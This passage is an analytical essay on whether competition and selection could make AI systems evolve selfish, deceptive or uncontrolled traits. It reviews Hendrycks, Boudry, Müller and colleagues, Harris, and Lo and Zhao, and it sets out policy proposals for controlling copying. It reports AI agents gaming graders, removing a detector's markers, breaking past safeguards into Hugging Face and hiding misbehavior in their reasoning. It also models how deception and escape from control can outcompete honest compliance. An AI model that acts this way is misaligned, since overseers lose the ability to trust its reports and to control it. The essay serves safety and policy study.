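Both industries have strict regulators, however. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over two decades under an agency that must approve each new aircraft design, and Hendrycks cites this record in calling for similar rules for AI. Boudry and Friederich likewise give regulation part of the credit, and they cite analysts who think nuclear rules have become so strict that they held the industry back. If so, governments kept dangerous reactors off the market, so safe ones did not win by outcompeting them. The two cases show that competition is compatible with safety when regulators limit what companies can sell, but they provide little evidence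 about competition without such limits.

Boudry and Friederich also discuss ways that AI differs from these technologies. A reactor has a few well-understood ways to fail, such as a loss of coolant, and engineers can analyze each one. A general-purpose AI system could help build a biological weapon, concentrate political power or cause harm that nobody has thought of. Engineers also understand reactors much better than trained models. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred plants for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Some of the farmers' experiments produced poisonous potatoes, but those potatoes did not become selfish.

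That answers the claim that opaque systems must become selfish, but it does not make them safe. A poisonous potato can kill someone without having a motive. A farmer can also throw out a bad crop before it spreads, but it is harder to withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

### Whether countermeasures can keep up

Hendrycks's fourth premise is that people cannot simply select against selfish traits. An AI system may behave well when bad behavior is likely to be penalized and badly at other times. Volkswagen sold cars whose software recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over, so regulators who meant to reward clean engines rewarded engines that were clean only during the test. Human societies have punished cheats for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because cheats restrain themselves when others are watching.

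According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller, Szathmáry and Steels draw a general rule from such cases: imperfect human control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape that control. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 unsafe AI agents happen to behave well in tests. A test catches only 5% of those 100, but 95% of the others.

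| | Openly unsafe | Disguised | Disguised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| After one test | 495 | 95 | 16% |
| After two tests | 25 | 90 | 78% |

The tests removed almost 99% of the unsafe agents, but most of the remaining ones are hard to detect. If people control copying, they can keep the number small. If the agents can copy themselves, the population may recover, and the same tests will then catch far fewer of them. An imperfect test is therefore much more useful while people still control reproduction.

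Boudry and Friederich object that arguments about deception can be circular. An AI system that hides its selfish aims to avoid being retrained must already have selfish aims, so deception cannot explain where those aims came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation needs deception to build up gradually over many generations without the designers responding.

The objection works against stories about scheming machines, but the agents in the table have no aims, and some just have faults that the tests don't reveal. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without intention, but he doubts that this is happening now. In his view, language models write deceptive text mainly because they learned from human writing, and developers retrain models that do it. But selection works the same way wherever the first deceptive answer came from, and the outcome depends on whether developers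 find the deceptive models before they build on them.

### Whether selecting for intelligence weakens control

Müller, Szathmáry and Steels think the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Breeders selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, which did not help the animals escape. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people or evading their control.

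Boudry responds with the example of chess programs. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and the best ones now play far better than any person, but they have not become harder to control. He concludes that a desire for power does not arise just because a system becomes more intelligent, and that someone would have to program that desire or let it evolve over thousands of generations.

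Chess programs show that the correlation is not universal, but they are an easy case because they don't need to know anything about their operators, the computers they run on or how people test them. An AI agent that manages computer networks needs such knowledge to do its job, and could also use it to get around restrictions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled enough to get past the company's safeguards, which did not require an evolved desire to survive.

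Breeders can also select for two traits at once, such as cleverness and obedience in dogs. Similarly, an AI company can reject a capable model that ignores instructions. In their reply to a commentary by Boudry in *PNAS*, Müller and colleagues argue that usefulness trades off against controllability. Most customers will lose little by choosing a controllable model if it is nearly as useful as the best alternative, but if it is much less useful, competition will favor models that are harder to control.

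### Rare failures that tests miss

Simple statistics support Müller and colleagues' warning that tests of behavior can miss rare failures. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

When n is large, the chance of passing all n tests falls to 5% at a failure rate of about 3/n. If a system passes 10,000 tests, a tester therefore cannot rule out with 95% confidence that it fails three times in 10,000 uses. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

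The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model behaves differently during tests, as the Volkswagen engines did, more tests of the same kind will not help. Aircraft engineers also face rare failures, but they can calculate the stress on a wing and test its parts separately. AI developers can only partly examine a model's internal workings.

A single model with no rivals could also have a rare, hidden fault, so this problem does not depend on evolution. Selection can make the problem worse if the fault comes with something customers want, or less serious if developers replace faulty models quickly and the fault does not pass to the next generation.

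### Five hard examples

Müller, Szathmáry and Steels describe breeder and ecosystem scenarios that match what Boudry and Friederich call domestication and going feral. Müller and his coauthors warn in the abstract of their April 2026 paper (printed in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*) that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

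Five examples that appear in the debate show how well the distinction works.

| Example | What starts a copy | Where variation comes from | What determines success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The program itself | Random errors | Getting memory and processing time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A search procedure that researchers designed | A language model that rewrites agents | Scores on coding tests |
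| Chess programs | Developers | Redesign and training | Playing strength |
| High-sugar beets | Growers | Mutation and crossbreeding | Sugar yield |
| Computer viruses | The virus itself | Mostly programmers | Infecting computers and avoiding detection |

The clearest example of a digital ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. It was a sealed-off environment in which short programs copied themselves and competed for space in a computer's memory. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites with only 45 soon appeared, which had lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbors. Nobody had designed the parasites, and they weren't intelligent. Tierra supports the claim that uncontrolled copying can produce selfish traits in simple systems, but its programs had no users, owners or regulators who could select against parasites.

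The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite it and tests the result. The new agents also become better at rewriting agents. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels think such techniques bring AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry considers the system a form of breeding, because researchers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have descendants.

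He is right about who sets the criteria, but this did not prevent every unwanted result. The system's developers reported that when they asked it to reduce false claims about having used a tool, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that their detector relied on. The developers could discard this agent because they noticed what it had done and it could not copy itself.

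Chess programs and high-sugar beets both fit the breeder scenario easily, although Müller and his coauthors ask who was controlling whom when people bred the beets. Boudry finds this question misleading, since growers wanted more sugar and got it. The beets can't spread unless someone plants them. But controlling how a plant reproduces doesn't protect everyone who eats the sugar. Similarly, a company could fully control an addictive chatbot and keep selling it because it is profitable.

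Computer viruses don't fit either scenario neatly. They copy themselves without permission, but Boudry and Friederich note that most don't mutate, so they can't evolve by themselves. Programmers supply most of the changes. Boudry cites the long contest between viruses and antivirus software as a reason to expect that feral AI would be a lasting nuisance rather than the end of the world. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

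The comparison may be too reassuring, because a computer virus that cannot redesign itself needs a programmer to improve it, while an AI agent might write its own improvements. Boudry also acknowledges that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he considers this a special case because a uniquely intelligent species was competing with much less intelligent ones. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help people fight feral ones, though this defense depends on the well-behaved systems staying ahead.

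### How near uncontrolled reproduction is

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they evolved without human control. Boudry also thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. The two sides disagree about how close the danger is. In his July 2026 commentary, Boudry called Müller and his coauthors' assessment "overstated".

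Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions, and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They agree that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities could allow AI systems to begin evolving without human control.

A population of self-copying AI systems can last only if each copy makes more than one successor, on average, before someone shuts it down. Suppose each copy tries twice to copy itself and succeeds 30% of the time. It leaves 0.6 successors on average, and an outbreak that starts with one copy dies out after an average of 2.5 copies, including the first. If the success rate rises to 60%, each copy leaves 1.2 successors on average, and the expected number of copies per generation grows almost ninefold in 12 generations.

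A moderate improvement in ability can therefore turn outbreaks that die out into one that keeps growing. The lack of a large outbreak so far is weak evidence that this threshold is far away. But copying in an experiment is also weak evidence that the threshold is close, because a real population would have to keep finding computers to run on while the computers' owners tried to remove it. The copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on in order to evolve.

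*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, finds that domestication is "not always a one-way process", though it can leave organisms poorly suited to life in the wild. AI systems trained to depend on their developers' computers might have a similar handicap, but they could overcome it much faster than animals or plants if they could rewrite their own code.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This goes further than the principle, which leaves room to weigh a measure's cost because it mentions cost-effectiveness. They also note that Hendrycks shares their alarm, but he reasons from much the same evolutionary principles,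 so his agreement is not independent evidence.

Müller and colleagues also warn of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objects that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while people have controlled AI from the start. Müller and colleagues reply that their point was that scientists knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter rules could have made this less likely.

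### Which motives selection would favor

Hendrycks and Boudry mostly discuss how AI systems behave. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research examine motives in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025). They start from the idea that a motive gains influence if it causes behavior that training rewards or that leads developers to deploy the model. Much of this selection happens while a developer trains a single model, but the same reasoning applies when developers choose which models to release.

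Suppose a developer scores three equally skilled models on 100 programming tasks. On 95 of them, only correct code passes. The other five have faulty checks that a model can cheat. Each model can solve 80% of each type of task without cheating.

| What the model wants | Passed, sound tasks | Passed, faulty tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do what the developer intended | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| To get a high score | 76 | 5 | 81 |
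| To gain power later, and so to be deployed now | 76 | 5 | 81 |

Selection slightly favors the models that cheat. The two that score 81 are equally likely to be selected, although one might be far more dangerous after release. Mallen and Shlegeris also consider models with a mixture of narrower drives that together produce high scores, such as a liking for tidy code and a habit of satisfying whatever check the model can see. Such a model need not have a single overall goal.

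If the developer repairs the five faulty tasks, all three models score 80. Selection then neither favors nor works against the intended motive. The outcome depends on which motives training tends to produce, which can't be determined from the scores. This answers part of Boudry and Friederich's argument that people will breed AI systems for obedience. Developers can select for obedient behavior, but several motives can produce it, and some of them might lead to different behavior once a model has more freedom.

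The reasoning also limits Hendrycks's conclusion, because selection need not favor a desire for survival. A model that only wants to do well on its current task may score just as highly. Showing that dangerous motives are likely would require evidence about how training forms motives, as well as evidence about competition.

### Harm without selfish AI

Some writers think competition could harm people even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to much the same outcome whichever people or machines take part. For example, if a manager refuses to automate, the company may replace the manager or lose business to a company that does automate.

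Critch imagines companies that hand more and more of their management to AI. They trade mainly with one another and work so fast that people can no longer follow what they do. Each company meets its own production goals, but together they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. This can happen even if none of the AI systems disobeys or wants to harm anyone.

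In this argument, the customers who determine which suppliers grow shift from mostly people to mostly automated companies. Suppose human customers make careful suppliers grow 10 percentage points faster than careless ones, while automated companies make them grow 10 points more slowly. If people account for 80% of purchases, careful suppliers grow 6 points faster overall. If people account for 40%, careful suppliers grow 2 points more slowly, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

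*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to governments and culture. Companies and states have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work, leaders will have less reason to care what people want. Citizens may still have the right to vote, but they will no longer be able to put pressure on leaders by striking or withholding taxes. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, automated companies could use their wealth to lobby for laws that favor more automation.

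AI systems could also harm culture without being selfish. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that people who rely on generative AI may become more alike in what they learn and create. With less variety to choose from, people would improve their ideas and techniques more slowly.

The domestication reply doesn't answer these arguments, because the arguments already assume that people, or companies acting for them, control each AI system. The arguments also don't require machines that reproduce by themselves. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* maintains that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help. That may be true of evolution in the strict sense, but people could lose most of their influence even while building the machines themselves, each for a sensible reason.

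A weak point in the arguments of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues is that the changes they describe would take time and would often be visible, so voters and governments could tax automated companies or limit what they do. Shareholders would also keep some power after they stopped working. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose the means to make such corrections before they agree that corrections are needed. So far, the evidence is mostly analogies to historical cases, such as states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. If a country automated most of its work and its citizens kept their influence over the government, that would be good evidence against the prediction.

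## Proposals for controlling which AI systems are copied

People can try to prevent such outcomes by controlling who may copy AI systems, the standard for choosing which ones to copy, or the records kept of their descent. Dog breeders do all three when they decide which dogs mate, judge the puppies and record the parents in a pedigree. By contrast, Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* calls house cats only partly domesticated, because most roam freely and choose their own mates.

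AI developers often have one kind of control without the others. Only OpenAI could copy GPT-4o, but its standard for releasing updates gave too much weight to users' approval, so it released one that flattered them. Uploaders to Hugging Face can name a model's parent, which gives a partial record of descent, but anyone can copy the models there.

### AI systems that design their successors

Choosing a good standard becomes harder if AI systems design their own successors. Harris models a world in which each system proposes new designs and people control the fitness of each design by deciding how much computing power it gets. They don't control what a system will design. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, and a lineage never returns to an earlier point on it. A system's successor might have little in common with it.

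In such a tree, a design's own fitness can be a poor guide to its long-term success. Suppose design A earns enough computing power to triple in number, but its successors only replace themselves. Design B and all its successors double in every generation. After ten generations, A has 3 descendants and B has 1,024.

Harris measures this long-term success with the lineage exponent, the average growth factor per generation over a very long time. If F₁ is the design's own fitness, F₂ the average fitness of its immediate successors, and so on, then:

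lineage exponent = (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₜ)^(1/t), as t grows without limit

The exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B. A lineage whose exponent is higher than that of all the others combined eventually makes up almost the whole population. A controller who looked only at the first generation would have expected A to dominate.

Fitness is not guaranteed to rise in the model, because each design could produce a worse one. Harris proved that average fitness approaches the highest level the tree can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every design has at least some fixed probability of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself.

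For example, suppose a design has a fitness of 2. One in ten of its offspring is a locked copy, and the rest are new designs with a fitness of 1 that never improve. Locked copies make up 10% of the population after one generation, 64% after five and 98% after ten. Without locking, the good design would disappear after one generation. It isn't enough for some of a design's offspring to be as fit as their parent, because their own offspring may be less fit, and average fitness can then keep fluctuating.

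Reaching the highest fitness doesn't guarantee safety. Even if 99.999% of a million running agents are close to the best design, ten are not, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Harris also found that without an upper limit on fitness, locking no longer prevents a large share of very poor designs from appearing repeatedly.

### Selection for ability and deception together

Harris then supposes that people give computing power both to systems that are useful and to systems that mislead them into thinking they are useful. Ability and deception each add to fitness, and a design can have either without the other. He proves that under the locking conditions, selection pushes both to their highest reachable levels.

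The table shows four designs that copy themselves exactly and start out equally common.

| Design | Fitness from ability | Fitness from deception | Total | Share after 10 generations | Share after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre, honest | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Mediocre, deceptive | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| Able, honest | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 13% | 3% |
| Able, deceptive | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 83% | 97% |

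Ability matters more than deception in this example, so honest, able systems easily beat mediocre deceivers. But they still lose to systems that are both able and deceptive. People would see the average system become more capable and might think their standard was working well.

Evaluators could reverse this result by giving no computing power to the deceptive designs they catch. They would need to catch more than one in six in each generation, because losing one-sixth of its copies would lower the deceptive design's fitness from 1.8 to 1.5, the fitness of the able, honest design. Deceptive designs would also spread less than honest ones if deception made them much worse at their work. Harris leaves out this possibility by treating deception and ability as independent.

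In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that the word "deception" fits current language models. He argues that a moth with false eyes on its wings survives because the pattern fools birds, whereas a deployed chatbot's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. That may be true of a single conversation. But if a company develops whichever model its testers find most convincing, the lineage's success does depend on convincing them, and this is enough for Harris's result even if the models have no motive to deceive.

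### Whether objective tests would help

Harris tentatively proposes allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks that a computer can score without human judgment. Systems would then gain nothing from charming an evaluator. He acknowledges that systems could still exploit flaws in the tasks.

Skill at cheating on a test can add to fitness just as deception does, so the same mathematics applies to such exploits. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, cheating on five faulty tasks raised a model's score from 80 to 81. If developers allocated computing power in proportion to score, the cheating model would grow 1.25% faster per generation than the honest one and would need about 370 generations to go from 1% of the population to half. The able, deceptive design in the table, which grows 20% faster than its honest rival, would need about 25 generations.

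An objective test can slow the spread of an unwanted trait and give people time to fix the test. This advantage disappears if a developer builds only on the model with the highest score, because a model with the trait then needs only one extra point to replace all the others in a single generation. So how the developer distributes computing power among models may matter as much as which test it uses.

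AI systems can try to manipulate automated graders. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The roughly 1,200 agents in that evaluation devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Some of the behavior people want has no objective test. It is harder for a computer to check whether a chatbot was right to tell someone to apologize than whether a program runs. A developer who chose which systems to copy using only computer-scored tests would get such behavior only by chance, or because it correlated with the tested skills.

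Every design in Harris's tree has a single parent, so the tree also leaves out merged models and others that draw on several lineages. The systems he models don't communicate with one another or adapt to what people do. The theorems show what can happen in a simplified world, and Harris presents his advice as provisional.

### Helpful behavior as insurance

Lo and Zhao, two researchers at MIT, describe how selection could favor helpful AI systems if people judge them well, whereas Harris wants to rely less on human judgment. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage consists of many running instances that share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all. They mention that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

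Each instance can spend some of its resources on a service to people or spend them all on making more copies. Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but after a shared failure people restore the instances that helped them, so a lineage can gain from helping.

Suppose a shared failure happens in 5% of training cycles, helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, and people restore only the instances that helped. An instance that doesn't help doubles in a normal cycle. The table compares lineages over 100 cycles with five failures.

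| Share of instances that help | Growth factor, normal cycle | Growth factor, failure | Final size relative to the fully helpful lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The lineage in which no instances help grows fastest until the first failure destroys it. The lineage in which half the instances help ends up the largest, even though helping always slows growth in normal times.

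Depending on people is not enough to produce this effect. If people restored all instances alike, selfish lineages would get the same protection without paying for it. Lo and Zhao derive the share of helpful instances that selection favors:

best share = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

Here p is the probability of a shared failure in a cycle, and c is how much an instance loses by helping. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures their accuracy, and at 50% they cannot tell the two apart. The variable a is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. If the formula is negative, selection favors no helping at all.

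With the numbers above, the best share is 0.05/0.10, or 50%, if people are perfectly accurate and the lineage cannot restore itself. The best share drops to 38% if people are 90% accurate, and to 14% if the lineage can also restore itself one-fifth as well as people can.

Helpfulness can disappear entirely while people still provide most of the support. In this example, selection favors no helping if people's accuracy is below 74%, even when the lineage cannot restore itself. It also favors no helping if the lineage restores itself at least 53% as well as people can, even when people make no mistakes. If failures happen in only 2% of cycles, these limits tighten to about 86% and 20%, so more reliable computers would weaken the incentive to help.

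People can strengthen the incentive by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times. Selection favors every instance helping if helpful instances receive enough extra reward on average to cover the cost. With 90% accuracy, helpful instances would be rewarded 90% of the time and unhelpful ones 10% of the time. A reward worth 12.5% of an instance's normal growth would then be enough to cover a 10% cost, because the average advantage from helping would be 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%.

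Lo and Zhao also identify several ways the arrangement can break down. A lineage may put resources into restoring itself, and once protecting itself this way takes fewer resources than helping, selection abruptly switches from favoring help to favoring self-reliance. If the number of AI systems grows, people may have to spread limited support over more of them. People may also leave the work of judging AI systems to others, because they benefit from good behavior whether or not they do any judging. A lineage that continues to help may still help too little to make up for the harm its other instances do.

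The model's fit with current AI systems is uncertain. Lo and Zhao assume that the instances of a lineage choose independently, but copies of one model often behave alike. If all of them did the same thing in each cycle, a lineage would gain nothing from mixing the two behaviors and would do best with only one. Also, after a failure, a company normally restarts its whole service without sorting instances by how helpful they were. The idea applies more naturally to a choice among models, for example if customers and governments kept supporting a reliable developer after an outage. Lo and Zhao regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

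### Why strong penalties can favor appearances

A controller could also punish unhelpful systems by limiting how much they may copy themselves. Lo and Zhao show that a harsh penalty can backfire when people make mistakes, so the harshest available limit may not be the best one.

The comparison covers four types of system. Self-directed systems ignore people's wishes. Compliant systems actually help people, which reduces their growth by 10%. Display systems give up 15% of their growth to look helpful, and escape systems give up 20% to copy themselves through channels that people don't control. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the self-directed and compliant systems, but never catch the other two types. The table shows each type's growth relative to a self-directed system that nobody punishes.

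| Penalty (share of growth lost) | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

A 90% penalty nearly eliminates open disobedience. But evaluators also impose it by mistake on one in ten compliant systems, which reduces the average growth of compliant systems by 9%. Systems that fake helpfulness then grow faster than systems that actually help. In this example, truly compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

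Better evaluation would help more than a harsher penalty. If evaluators misjudged only 5% of systems, compliant systems would outgrow systems that fake compliance, even under the maximum penalty. The same would be true at the original error rate if faking put a system at a disadvantage of at least 19%, for example because evaluators also watched how systems behaved in ordinary use.

Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping. The learning happened within individual models, so the experiment supports the point about penalties more than the point about competing lineages.

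### Central control of copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to prevent systems of the escape type from arising. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is that the reproduction of AI systems remain under "absolute and complete" centralized human control.

They ask for so much because imperfect control favors the systems that escape it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they warn that such control is "bound to undermine its own efficiency".

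This is a good reason to aim for complete control, but partial control is still useful. Suppose 1,000 AI systems start copying themselves without permission, and each copy makes 0.6 more on average before someone removes it. The copying eventually stops, after about 1,500 new copies in total. If one new copy in 10,000 can evade removal, the chance that at least one such copy appears is about 14%. If better controls reduce the average to 0.2, there are about 250 new copies, and the chance falls to about 2.5%.

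The calculation assumes that evasion arises by accident. Systems that could study the controls and redesign themselves would evade them more often, making partial control less useful. This is one reason to prevent the first outbreaks rather than rely on cleaning up after them.

Absolute control would also be very hard to establish, because people have stored many open models on their own computers and no authority could find every copy. A single controller's mistake could affect every lineage. If many people choose which systems to copy by different standards, a fault that one of them overlooks may still lead others to reject the system.

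### Assessing whether a system can evolve

Rana and Singh propose a more selective approach, in which regulators would identify the systems that can evolve and apply strict controls to those. In their "evolvability risk assessment", regulators would look for five properties, which the table applies to examples discussed earlier.

| Property | Open models on Hugging Face | Agents in the token market | Darwin Gödel Machine | Computer viruses |
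|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself or starts new instances | Mostly no | No | No | Yes |
| Passes on prompts, memories, code or other lasting changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a way to vary, such as fine-tuning or rewriting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Faces selection, for example by tests or markets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has access to outside tools or computers | Depends on the user | No | Within the experiment | Yes |

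Inheritance, variation and selection are so common that an assessment based on them alone would flag almost every open model. The examples differ mainly in whether a system can start its own copies and access external computers. A system with all five properties could evolve without anyone's help, but none of these examples clearly has them all.

Rana and Singh consider the assessment urgent because the properties are starting to appear together. They cite Continual Harness, a research system in which an agent improves its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents without restarting.

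The proposals would also allow a system to be released only under specific limits. An agent could not obtain cloud computing power or deploy itself without supervision. It would run in an isolated environment, an independent log would record its riskier actions, and developers would have to show that they could still shut it down in unfamiliar conditions. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke so that data centers could refuse to run it, although this would not stop anyone whose computers don't check for the signature.

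Developers of powerful agents would also have to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models and the models used to calculate rewards. If a company found that a teacher model had passed an unwanted preference to its students, the records would show which models to check. They would also help researchers distinguish selection from copying bias. Records don't stop anyone from copying a model, but without them a regulator may not know which models have inherited a fault.

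Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds, but most of their limits are yes-or-no rules, and they don't say how long a memory must last or how much outside access is too much. A useful rule would also have to distinguish an ordinary coding agent that starts five helpers for an afternoon from an agent that rents a server and leaves a copy running there after its owner has stopped the original, because both create new instances.

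### The dispute over precaution

Boudry objects to Müller and colleagues' appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. He argues that people who apply it tend to count the possible harm from a new technology but not the harm from doing without it.

He gives several examples. Fear of radiation held back nuclear energy, and he says the fossil fuels burned instead caused tens of thousands of premature deaths. Campaigns against genetically modified crops delayed Golden Rice, which could have prevented blindness from vitamin A deficiency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

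These examples show that caution can kill people, but in each the feared harm was limited or unlikely. Boudry accepts that AI may be different. He notes that Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and longtime critic of the precautionary principle, allows for an "anti-catastrophe principle" when the possible harm is extreme and irreversible.

Boudry also endorses Müller and his coauthors' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the measure that most directly addresses uncontrolled evolution. A ban would not stop criminals, but it would make accidents less likely and give authorities a reason to act early.

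The disagreement about precaution matters more for measures that would sacrifice large benefits. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would do little harm, because few customers need an agent that spreads without permission. Absolute central control of copying could end the open sharing of models, on which many researchers and small companies depend. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as losing open sharing, central control would be justified only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Müller and colleagues advise preparing for the worst outcome, but that advice isn't enough to determine whether a particular measure meets this test.

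### When to act

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. At first the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The QWERTY keyboard became hard to replace in this way once typists and manufacturers had settled on it.

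Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. By that standard, delaying the release of a model's weights is better than publishing them too early, because a developer can end a delay but cannot recall the copies. Lineage records also meet that standard. A developer can easily record a model's parents when it makes the model, whereas researchers who reconstruct family trees years later have to work with missing tags.

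In Lo and Zhao's model, waiting too long after controls end to reward helpful systems could also leave few of them to reward. Suppose helping reduces a lineage's growth in each training cycle by 5%, shared failures are rare and people treat all systems alike. If there were equal numbers of fully helpful and self-directed instances when controls ended, there would be only about 8 helpful instances for every 100 self-directed ones after 50 cycles, and fewer than 1 after 100.

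The decline can also be too slow to notice. In three of Lo and Zhao's simulated cases, the average share of helpful behavior stayed at 87% or more throughout the first human generation after controls ended. Selection would eventually have reduced it to between 20% and 48%. An inspector who visited during that generation might conclude the systems no longer needed supervision.

### Who would have to agree

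Good timing won't help much if rivals gain by ignoring the controls. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming, which no one chose for humanity as a whole. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. The larger farming communities tended to win fights over territory, so hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming.

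Assadi argues that such a future would be hard to prevent without a world government, strong coordination among many states, or technology that makes defense much easier than attack. A world government could forbid a practice that gives its users an advantage, and coordinating states could agree not to use it. With strong defenses, a community could refuse to use it without fear of conquest.

The proposals for AI rely on the same three conditions. Absolute control of copying would need something close to a world authority. Lifland wants countries to agree to slow AI development, which would be a form of coordination. Boudry hopes that well-behaved AI systems will hunt down feral ones, which depends on strong defenses.

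Assadi's argument also gives a way to estimate a minimum probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that no world government will form, a 60% chance that states will then fail to coordinate, and a 50% chance that defense will then be too weak. The chance that all three will happen is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 21% or less for the result to fall below 1%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, but he concludes that only someone very confident about these outcomes can dismiss the possibility.

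The estimate is a minimum only if competition always decides the outcome when all three conditions are missing. Countries keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi replies that they may be able to do so only temporarily. People today are rich enough to bear the disadvantages, and technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to favor the practices best suited to it. If growth and invention slowed, competitive pressure to drop disadvantageous practices could return.

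He also does not assume that an evolutionary future would be bad, and he warns that trying to prevent one could create other dangers. A world government strong enough to control all copying of AI could abuse that power, with no one outside it to object.

Agreements among states carry less of this risk but are harder to keep. Assadi lists hidden information and the difficulty of making binding promises among the obstacles. A country that agreed to ban self-replicating agents would want to know whether its rivals were secretly developing them. Signed variants and lineage records could make this easier to check if inspectors could compare them with what was running in the data centers.
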